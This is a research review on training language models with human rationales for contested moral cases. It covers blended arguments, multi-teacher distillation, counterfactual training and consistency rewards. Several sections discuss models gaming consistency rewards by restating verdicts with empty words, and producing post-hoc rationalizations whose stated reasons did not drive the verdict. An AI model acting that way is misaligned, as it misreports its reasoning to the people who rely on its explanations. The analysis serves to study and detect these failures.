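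Both halves of the output imitate one person, so it is not a blended argument as defined here. It does show that a model can turn alternative reasons into a single incoherent one if a training target contains both. Sarumi and colleagues present this output as the better of two models' explanations. The other model, given the same text and statement, ended with three probabilities apparently copied from its prompt, which no annotator would endorse as a reason either.

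Comparing an output with a human reference is a poor way to catch this fault. Each half of the contradictory explanation resembles one half of the reference, so both would score well on measures of shared wording or similar meaning. A single printed example also does not show how often the fault occurs.

### Merging several lines of reasoning

Some researchers combine reasoning from several sources on purpose. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three large reasoning models acted as teachers and solved 817 maths problems. The researchers then built training data for a student model in three ways:

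- They kept the best complete solution to each problem.
- They had GPT-5-mini merge the teachers' complete solutions into one, combining the parts that were consistent. This is their *Integration* baseline.
- They had the teachers build a solution together, one step at a time. At each step, every teacher proposed a continuation of the text so far, and the researchers kept those that made the known correct answer most likely. This is their own method, CoRD.

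The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter student on two sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AIME25. For comparison, the researchers also merged solutions that a single teacher had produced at different sampling temperatures.

| Training data | Solutions with the correct answer | Student on AIME24 | Student on AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 53.8% |
| Best complete solution | 84.8% | 75.0% | 62.1% |
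| Merged solutions, three teachers | 91.2% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| Merged solutions, one teacher | 88.6% | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Built step by step, three teachers | 93.1% | 79.6% | 70.2% |

The merged solutions reached the correct answer more often than the best complete solutions, but training on them severely hurt the student's performance. Disagreement between teachers can't be the main cause, because merging one teacher's solutions hurt it just as much. Yun and colleagues blame shortening, since the merging model often reduced nearly 30,000 tokens of reasoning to a brief, shallow solution. A stronger merging model raised the share of merged solutions with correct answers to 96.2%, but the student still scored only 17.3% and 12.9%.

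A merged solution can also end with the right answer even though its reasoning barely supports it. Yun and colleagues scored how strongly each solution's reasoning predicted the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The merged solutions from three teachers averaged 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the best complete solutions. The gap is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same score to choose the best solutions.

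Training on merged solutions did much less damage on biomedical questions with long written answers, which are closer to human rationales. The student scored 83.0% after this training, compared with 86.0% without training and 88.4% after training on the best complete solutions.

The step-by-step results show that text from several sources can form a sound argument when each source builds on the earlier steps. But the teachers all worked toward the same known answer. On a moral case, someone would have to choose the verdict first. The method would then keep the claims that best led to that verdict, regardless of who believed them, and so would readily produce both blended arguments and post-hoc rationalizations.

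### Combinations that are not blends

A model can draw on annotators who disagree without inventing a view that none of them holds. One way to do this is *Overton pluralism*, which means presenting several defensible views separately. In the nurse case, such an answer could say that some people condemn the lie because it breaks trust, while others accept it because it comforts the patient. No annotator would give the whole answer as a verdict, but B, D and E could each find their own view in it.

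Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to answer in this way. The models list named perspectives with an explanation for each and then write a summary. The training rewards them for covering a set of reference perspectives, for avoiding duplicates and for following the format. (A model generated the references, and people reviewed them.)

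The summary is the weak point, because a blend could reappear there. The reward checks that the summary reuses the names of the perspectives, but not that it attributes the right reasons to each. A summary that put D's reason under B's name could still receive the full reward.

Another legitimate combination adds a premise that removes an apparent contradiction. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. The two facts fit together if her job includes buying coffee for her colleagues. An explanation succeeds if it makes the second statement likely without contradicting the first.

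Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas tested 13 models on 195 pairs of contradictory sentences. Success rates ranged from 11% to 63%, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. Most models avoided contradicting the first sentence more often than they made the second likely. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged the explanations. On the 79 explanations where two human judges agreed, the language model's judgment matched theirs 82.3% of the time.

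The study leaves out conflicts of opinion, and its two tests would not distinguish a reconciliation from a blended argument. The blended argument about the nurse adds the premise about nurses repeating harmless lies. That premise makes "wrong" more likely and doesn't contradict the claim that this particular lie is harmless, so the argument would probably pass. An explanation that reconciles facts only has to be one that could be true, at least at first, while a moral reconciliation also needs people on each side who accept it.

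People may accept an argument they would never have written. Someone who reads the point about repeated lies, for example, might find it convincing. So researchers should ask annotators whether they endorse the finished argument, rather than infer the answer from their earlier rationales.

One person can also sincerely hold an unusual mix of views. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, give the example of a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. They tested models on answers from a US survey panel, where people's opinions often differ from what their background suggests. Their method raised one Llama model's average accuracy over seven topics from 28.8% to 40.7%, so the model still got most answers wrong.

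Chu and colleagues also note that finetuning tends to average out unusual traits. Rationale finetuning could therefore erase real combinations of views while creating ones that nobody holds. A real combination can produce the same text as an invented one. If a sixth annotator believed that the nurse's lie harms nobody but condemned it for what nurses would do next, the blended argument would be that annotator's own view.

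### How to find blended arguments

None of the studies described here asked annotators whether they would endorse a model's argument as a whole. A suitable test could work as follows:

1. Split the output into its verdict and its separate claims.
2. Match each part to the annotators who wrote it or clearly implied it.
3. Flag the output if its parts come from annotators with opposed verdicts.
4. Show the annotators the flagged outputs, a sample of the others, and human rationales for the same cases, without saying which are which. Ask whether they would accept the verdict and the reasons together as their own view.
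5. Compare how often they endorse the model's outputs with how often they endorse one another's rationales.

For the blended argument about the nurse, the matches would be:

| Part of the output | Annotators |
|---|---|
| The lie is wrong. | A, B, C |
| It comforts him. | D, E |
| It harms nobody. | D, E |
| Nurses will repeat lies that harm nobody. | none |
| Patients will stop believing them. | B, roughly |

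The output draws on both sides, so step 3 flags it.

That rule would miss the three-premise argument, because F, G and H all gave the same verdict. A stricter rule flags any output that no single annotator accepts in full. If $S_i$ is the set of annotators who accept part $i$, the rule flags the output when

$$\bigcap_i S_i = \varnothing.$$

In the three-premise argument, G and H accept the first claim, F and H the second, and F and G the third, so no one accepts all three. No one supports the verdict "wrong" either, which alone would be enough to flag the output.

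Applying the stricter rule requires knowing what the annotators accept, and their rationales show only part of that. Annotator A may well agree that the lie comforts the patient but have had no reason to mention it. If the matching used only the original rationales, either rule would flag C's fuller answer, which concedes that the lie comforts the patient, even though C wrote it. A flag is therefore only a reason to ask the annotators whether they endorse the argument.

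The matching will also make mistakes. Fu and colleagues had a model match generated perspectives to reference ones by similarity, and it often matched several perspectives to the same reference. Some shared words with the question, some used common moral or legal phrases, and some began the same way but made different points. In the nurse case, the matching could treat "It breaks his trust" and "It breaks his heart" as the same objection.

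Fu and colleagues reduced these errors by masking frequent words from the question and accepting a match only when each sentence was the other's best match. They also used each reference only once. Here, that rule would let only one of D and E receive the match, even though they wrote the same sentence. Researchers should group identical reasons before matching.

The comparison in step 5 matters because people often reject one another's reasons. Suppose D and E endorse each other's rationales, while A, B and C each endorse only their own. If researchers didn't count writers' votes for their own rationales, three of the five human rationales would count as arguments that no annotator endorses.

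If the model trained on a case, the writers of the human rationales should vote too, because a good output may closely copy one person's rationale. If the case is new to the model, it is fairer to compare its output with rationales by people who don't vote.

Existing data can't provide this baseline. The peer judgments in VariErr NLI show only whether an explanation made sense for its label, and a person can agree that it did and still hold the opposite view. Judges differ in strictness, so the same people should rate both the human and the model texts.

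Endorsement can be misleading because an annotator may reject a fair statement of their own view over one clumsy phrase, or accept a fluent argument for a verdict they never gave, as many people did in the choice-blindness experiments. Asking annotators for a verdict before showing them any rationale would reveal some cases where they accept an argument against their own verdict, although some of these may be genuine changes of mind.

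The result also depends on how many annotators vote. If 10% of the population would endorse an argument, the chance that none of five randomly chosen annotators endorses it is 59%. With 32 annotators, the chance is only 3%. Researchers usually can't contact the people who wrote forum comments, so they would have to recruit new annotators for the Moral Dilemma Dataset. They could then choose how many to recruit and record more of what each person accepts.

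## Which training choices keep verdict and rationale together?

Developers can change the training data, the information the model receives, or the behaviour they reward. None of these choices targets all three failures, and some that reduce one can encourage another.

| Training choice | What it could reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each rationale with its author's verdict | mismatches | almost none |
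| Drop pairs that fail a validity review | mismatches | a second round of annotation, and perhaps minority views |
| Tell the model whose judgment to reproduce | mismatches, blended arguments | many examples from each annotator |
| Train on rationales for different verdicts | mismatches, post-hoc rationalization | extra rationales where people agree |
| Reward consistency | mismatches | a reward that the model can satisfy with empty words |
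| Weight several teachers | none directly | several large models |

The middle column follows from how each method works. The experiments below all come from tasks other than moral judgment.

### Pairing and filtering the data

Pairing each rationale with its author's own verdict prevents the errors that arise when a developer attaches the majority verdict to everyone's rationales. It doesn't fix a rationale that didn't support its author's verdict in the first place.

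A validity review like VariErr's second round can remove some of those, but only if developers use its results. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that used only VariErr's first round, before the review. Agreement between annotators rose after Weber-Genzel and colleagues applied the review, but that doesn't show what a finetuned model would write.

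Reviewing rationales can also remove minority views. Suppose the five annotators of the nurse case review one another, approve only rationales whose verdict they share, and keep a rationale if at least half of the other four approve it. The rationales from A, B and C get two approvals each and are kept. Those from D and E get one each and are removed, so a contested case becomes unanimous. Asking reviewers whether an explanation makes sense for its label, as in VariErr, is better than asking whether they agree with the label, but reviewers may confuse the two questions.

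Even a mild bias changes the proportions. If reviewers reject 10% of the majority's rationales and 30% of the minority's, a minority of 40% shrinks to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = 0.34.$$

Developers can restore the 40% by giving the surviving minority examples more weight in the loss, but weighting can't bring back a reason that only one person gave.

It would be safer to delete a pair only when its own author rejects it, and to recheck it when only peers do. In VariErr, this rule would remove a third fewer pairs than following the peers' judgments would. It will leave more errors in the data, but Leonardelli and colleagues note that many researchers now prefer to preserve disagreement rather than eliminate it.

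Another option is to keep ambiguous rationales and train a separate model on them. In *How Ambiguous Are the Rationales for Natural Language Reasoning?*, Kim (2024) trained one model on all the rationales and used its predictions before and after training to estimate how ambiguous each rationale was. Kim then trained a second copy of the model only on the rationales with above-average ambiguity. Together, the two models averaged 62.6% accuracy across four question-answering datasets, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier method of its kind. Kim measured only accuracy, so it's unknown whether the answers followed from the rationales any better.

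### Telling the model whose judgment to reproduce

Annotator conditioning tells the model which annotator to imitate, so it predicts from that person's distribution instead of the mixture. If the model is imitating C, a phrase that several annotators might use, such as "He is dying", should not make it switch to D. Good conditioning should therefore reduce both mismatches and blended arguments. It does not address post-hoc rationalization, because the model can still produce C's verdict through one process and C's rationale through another.

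Sarumi and colleagues built such a system for VariErr NLI. A language model called DeBERTa turns the text and the statement into a vector $h$. The system appends a learned vector $u_a$ of 64 numbers for annotator $a$ (the *annotator embedding*) and a vector $m_a$ for that person's gender, age, nationality and education:

$$z = [h;\, u_a;\, m_a].$$

A classifier uses $z$ to predict which labels the annotator chose. With only four annotators, each has a unique combination of demographic traits, so $m_a$ may do little more than identify the person a second time.

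A second model, Flan-T5, writes the explanation. Sarumi and colleagues connected it to the classifier in two ways:

- The *post-hoc explainer* receives a text prompt with the item, the labels, a description of the annotator and a special token for that annotator. In training, the labels are the annotator's real ones. In use, the classifier's predicted probabilities take their place.
- The *prefixed bridge* is a small network that converts $z$ into a series of vectors and puts them in front of Flan-T5's input. Training adjusts the bridge and Flan-T5 but leaves the classifier unchanged.

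| | Macro-F1 for labels | Label sets exactly right | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, from an earlier study | 70.5 | – | – | – |
| Post-hoc explainer | 92.3 | 92.2 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Prefixed bridge | 93.9 | 92.4 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last two columns compare each generated explanation with the annotator's own. Each explainer score is an average over three runs.

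It's hard to see how modelling explanations could substantially improve label prediction, as Sarumi and colleagues conclude it does. Training the post-hoc explainer cannot alter the classifier, and training the bridge keeps the classifier frozen. If the classifier supplies the labels, they should be the same with or without an explainer.

One possible cause is that the post-hoc explainer's test prompts contained the annotators' real labels, which would have made high scores easy to get. But the described procedure inserts probabilities instead, and the system apparently followed it in at least one case, since one printed explanation ends with three probabilities. (If they follow the paper's order, the largest is for "neutral", although the explanation argues for "contradiction".) Leaked labels in the text prompt also wouldn't obviously explain the bridge's score.

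A change in evaluation seems a more likely cause. The 70.5 comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, not from a new run. In it, Sarumi, Welch and Braun warn that a model that leads under one evaluation scheme may not lead under another. The later study also used a separate development set to tune the probability at which a label counts as chosen. Tuning alone would rarely add more than 20 points, so the cause remains uncertain. Running the classifier alone on the same test items, with the same thresholds, would probably settle the question.

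The new scores are also surprisingly high for this data. When VariErr's annotators reread their own label–explanation pairs, they confirmed only 88.6% of them. A model that gets 92% of the label sets exactly right would be predicting people's judgments about as reliably as the annotators confirmed their own, though predicting a full set of labels is a different measure from confirming single pairs.

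The difference between the two explainers means little. They differ by 0.2 percentage points on exact matches, but the test set has 50 items and four annotators, which gives at most 200 label sets, so a single set changes the score by at least half a point. For a single annotator, one item changes the score by two points, and the largest gap (97.1% against 92.0%) amounts to two or three items. Sarumi and colleagues ran no significance tests for this reason and describe the patterns for individual annotators as indicative only.

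The bridge's explanations were closer in meaning to the annotator's for three of the four people and further away for the fourth. These scores don't show that conditioning helped, because the study had no explainer without annotator information. They also don't measure mismatches, since an explanation can resemble the annotator's and still contradict the predicted label. Both explainers are designed to generate explanations after the classifier has chosen the labels, though the bridge at least gives the explainer access to the representation that produced those labels.

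Training took only 15 to 20 minutes per model. Getting enough data is harder, because each annotator contributed about 375 training explanations and many forum commenters will have left only a few. An alternative is to put a person's earlier judgments in the prompt, so that a new annotator could supply a few judgments without any retraining. Leonardelli and colleagues describe one competition entry that used ten examples per annotator and another that used as many as possible, although these systems had to predict labels, not rationales.

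### Training on reasons for another verdict

A model that writes its rationale before its verdict can still ignore the rationale and predict the verdict from the case alone. Counterfactual training is meant to prevent this by showing the model the same case with a different rationale and a different verdict. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues applied it to questions about everyday knowledge, with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter T5 as the student.

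They first had to get better rationales from the teacher. When they read 100 rationales by GPT-3, they found that 42% added no new information and 37% didn't justify the answer. Their solution was *contrastive decoding*, which favours words that become more likely because of the correct answer. For each possible token $t_i$, it calculates

$$G(t_i) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid q, a, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, a', t_{<i})},$$

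where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the correct answer and $a'$ is either a wrong answer or nothing. The teacher then picks the token with the best combination of ordinary probability and $G$. If $a'$ is the opposite verdict, the sum of $G$ over a whole rationale is the first form of Zhao and Daumé's consistency score, so the method builds consistency in word by word.

Asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote "The back is not a fruit" with ordinary decoding. With contrastive decoding, it wrote that manual labour can cause back pain. Human raters judged that 48% of the ordinary rationales supported their answers, compared with 63% of those written in contrast to a wrong answer. The raters saw only 100 rationales for each method, and their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

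The counterfactual part then works as follows:

1. Pick a wrong answer and have the teacher write a rationale for it.
2. Put that rationale in the student's output, as if the student had written it.
3. Train the student to give the wrong answer next.

A tag marks these examples so that they don't confuse the student about its main task. The loss counts only the answer, so the student learns to follow such a rationale but not to write one.

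The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions. The second column shows how much the student's rationales helped another model predict the student's answers. The last column shows how far the student's accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in each rationale at random.

| Student's training | Gain from rationales (points) | Accuracy | Fall with scrambled rationales (points) |
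|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | 8.7 | 75.7% | 1.1 |
| Ordinary teacher rationales | 10.6 | 75.2% | 12.3 |
| Contrastive rationales | 16.0 | 75.3% | 21.3 |
| Ordinary rationales, plus counterfactual training | 15.2 | 75.0% | 54.4 |
| Contrastive rationales, plus counterfactual training | 17.9 | 75.4% | 61.0 |

Counterfactual training affected sensitivity to scrambling much more than contrastive decoding did, even with ordinary rationales. On the other three datasets, the full method was 3 to 5 points less accurate than training on human rationales. Wang and colleagues suspect that students trained on human rationales gained accuracy by using shortcuts from question to answer.

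The first row looks bad for rationale finetuning, but the student trained on human rationales probably disregarded garbled text and followed clear text. Wang and colleagues conclude that this student largely ignored its own rationales. However, its accuracy rose by 22.8 points, to about 98.5%, when they replaced those rationales with the annotators', and a student that ignored rationales couldn't have improved so much. The 61-point fall is also hard to interpret, because it leaves accuracy at about 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Scrambling must have done more to that student than remove its reasons.

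The teacher's rationales may also reveal the answer. Supplying them to the fully trained student raised its accuracy by 24.6 points, to 100%, and many of the printed examples end by restating the answer. Wang and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' measure but calculate only the simple difference in accuracy, without separating out the rationales that reveal the answer. Some of the improvement in the second column could therefore come from clearer restatements of the answer.

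The method needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, an extra pass through the teacher for each token, and additional training examples. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales, so developers may need the method more as models grow.

#### Using human disagreement instead

People who disagree about a moral case give rationales that lead to different verdicts, so the data already contain the contrast that Wang and colleagues had to manufacture. From the nurse's case alone, a model can predict "wrong" only with a probability of 0.6. A rationale-first model can predict with certainty "wrong" after reading "It breaks the trust that nurses depend on" and "acceptable" after reading "It comforts him and harms nobody". Training on both examples therefore rewards attention to the rationale. It needs no tag or false answer, because each rationale and verdict are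 someone's real view.

The approach has limits. People's reasons differ in style as well as content, so a model might learn that D's phrasing goes with "acceptable" without learning why. Bare facts such as "He is dying" can accompany either verdict, so they teach the model nothing about how rationale and verdict are linked. A model that writes its verdict first can only learn from this training to fit its rationale to that verdict.

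Cases on which everyone agrees provide no opposed rationales, and NormLens annotators split between "wrong" and "okay" on only a quarter of the cases. For the rest, a developer could have someone write a reason for the unpopular verdict. If a nurse pockets a patient's watch, for example, the reason might be "He had promised it to her". The loss should then count only the verdict, as in Wang and colleagues' method, because training on the reason too would teach the model to invent facts to justify theft.

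A developer could test whether contested data has this effect by replacing the model's rationales on new cases. If the developer substitutes D's reason for the model's own and the verdict stays "wrong", the model is still judging from the case alone. Comparing two models trained on equally varied rationales, one with opposing verdicts and one without, would show how much the opposing verdicts contribute.

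### Rewarding consistency

Developers can also reward outputs whose verdict matches their rationale. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that checks the actions of software agents. The model looks at a screenshot and a proposed action, such as a click, writes a reason, and then judges whether the action is correct. During reinforcement learning, it sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then judged the action incorrect.

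They added a reward for consistency. A program counts words in the reason from a positive list, such as "valid", and a negative list, such as "incorrect". If the counts are equal, another language model reads the reason and chooses "yes" or "no". The output earns the reward if the result matches its final judgment. The total reward is

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}.$$

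Each part is 0 or 1, and $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the output.

| Training | Correct judgments | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency reward | 66.12% | 90.51% |
| With the consistency reward | 65.31% | 99.59% |

On the 738 test items, that means 70 inconsistent outputs without the reward and three with it. Accuracy was six items lower with the reward, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues had already discarded training examples where GPT-4o, which wrote the reasons, disagreed with the correct label, so this filtering alone didn't prevent mismatches. The comparison has no figure for the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether that stage caused the mismatches.

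The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because the same rule gave the reward and measured the result. The model could have learned to use words from the right list, which it can do by restating the verdict. In the earlier example of leakage ("Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody, so what she did was wrong."), a moral version of the rule might count "comforts" as positive and "harms" as negative, ignoring "nobody". The final "wrong" would then break the tie and earn the reward, although the reasons still support "acceptable".

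This formula has another problem in moral cases, because someone has to decide which verdict counts as accurate. If the majority's verdict does, D's coherent answer earns 0.10 (assuming a correct layout), while the incoherent "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody" earns 0.95. To fix this, a reward for consistency would need far more weight, or the accuracy reward would have to be based on the verdict of the particular annotator the model is imitating.

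#### Preference training

Zhao and Daumé used their prediction–explanation consistency score as a training signal. For each review and prediction, they sampled 80 explanations from the model and ranked them by score. They paired explanations from the top and bottom 10% for hotel reviews, and from the top and bottom 5% for product reviews. They then applied *direct preference optimization*, which makes the higher-scoring explanation in each pair more likely relative to the other while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

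| Model and reviews | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 |

All six averages rose, but three stayed below zero. Preference training of this kind mostly selects from what a model can already write, and Mistral had little to learn from because even its best sampled explanations for each hotel review averaged −2.1.

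The score has the same weakness as the word lists. Suppose the judge gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 from the nurse case, and 0.99 after reading the restated verdict above. That rationale scores

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 4.2,$$

compared with 2.5 for B's reason in the earlier example. Preference training would favour the contradiction with the restatement over the sound argument.

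In one example from Zhao and Daumé, the trained model's explanation opens with "The review is truthful for the following reasons", while the earlier model's explanation starts with its reasons. The trained model's explanation scored 2.0, up from −2.7 for the earlier model's. The reasons changed too, so the opening may account for little of the rise, and this is only one example. Removing such sentences and rescoring the explanations would measure how much they affect the score.

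In a second test, Zhao and Daumé trained student models on 10 or 20 of a teacher's predictions and explanations, then had them predict the teacher's verdicts on new reviews without seeing any explanations. Students that learned from the consistency-trained explanations did better in all six settings, by 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points. Explanations that only repeated the teacher's predictions would have added little, since the students already had those predictions, so the preference training seems to have made the explanations more informative about how the teacher classifies reviews.

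The method changes only the explanation, which comes after the prediction is fixed, so it doesn't make the model decide for the stated reasons. In the nurse case, the model would learn to write B's reason instead of D's after "wrong". That removes a mismatch, but it could also make the model better at post-hoc rationalization. The method requires many samples per case and access to the model's probabilities, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on questions with two possible answers.

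Developers can make either reward harder to game by deleting statements of the verdict before scoring and by using a separate judge. They should also reserve a different check for the final evaluation, such as whether the rationale predicts the verdict on a related case.

### Choosing between teachers

Some distillation methods deal with conflicting sources by giving more weight to those that suit the student. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, trained small models on reasoning from four large ones. For every question, their method, COMPACT, weights the teachers' rationales by three scores:

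- *Adaptability* is how much the rationale raises the student's probability of the correct answer, especially at words such as "therefore".
- *Consensus* is how closely the rationale relates to the other teachers' rationales in the student's internal representations.
- *Difficulty* is the student's average loss on the rationale, which lowers the weight.

The loss also includes a penalty when the student's probabilities for the final answer depend on which teacher's rationale it has read.

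With COMPACT, a multi-teacher training method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student improved from 77.2% to 82.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 30.3% to 46.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Averaging the parameters of students trained on different teachers gave 81.6% and 37.9%. COMPACT was usually the best method, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, another multi-teacher method reached 58.1% on MATH500, compared with 56.2% for COMPACT. Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers followed from the rationales.

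Conflicting rationales from teacher models resemble conflicting human rationales in some ways. The student sees different text for the same input, the sources have recognizable styles, and their updates can pull the parameters in different directions. But the teachers' questions have correct answers. When two teachers give different answers to a maths problem, at least one is wrong, and an unusual rationale is more likely to contain a mistake, whereas an unusual moral rationale may just reflect a minority view.

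Most of COMPACT would therefore be harmful on contested cases. Adaptability requires a correct verdict, and contested cases have no agreed one. The consensus score would probably favour D and E in the nurse case because they wrote the same sentence, and it could suppress an unusual objection in other cases. Removing the consensus score lowered performance by about 5% in Cui and colleagues' tests, but those tests had one right answer per question.

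The penalty on changing answers would do the most to separate the verdict from the rationale. The verdict should be "wrong" after A's rationale and "acceptable" after D's, but the penalty pushes the model towards the same verdict after both. On contested cases, it would therefore teach the model to ignore the rationale, whereas counterfactual training teaches the model to let the rationale decide the verdict.
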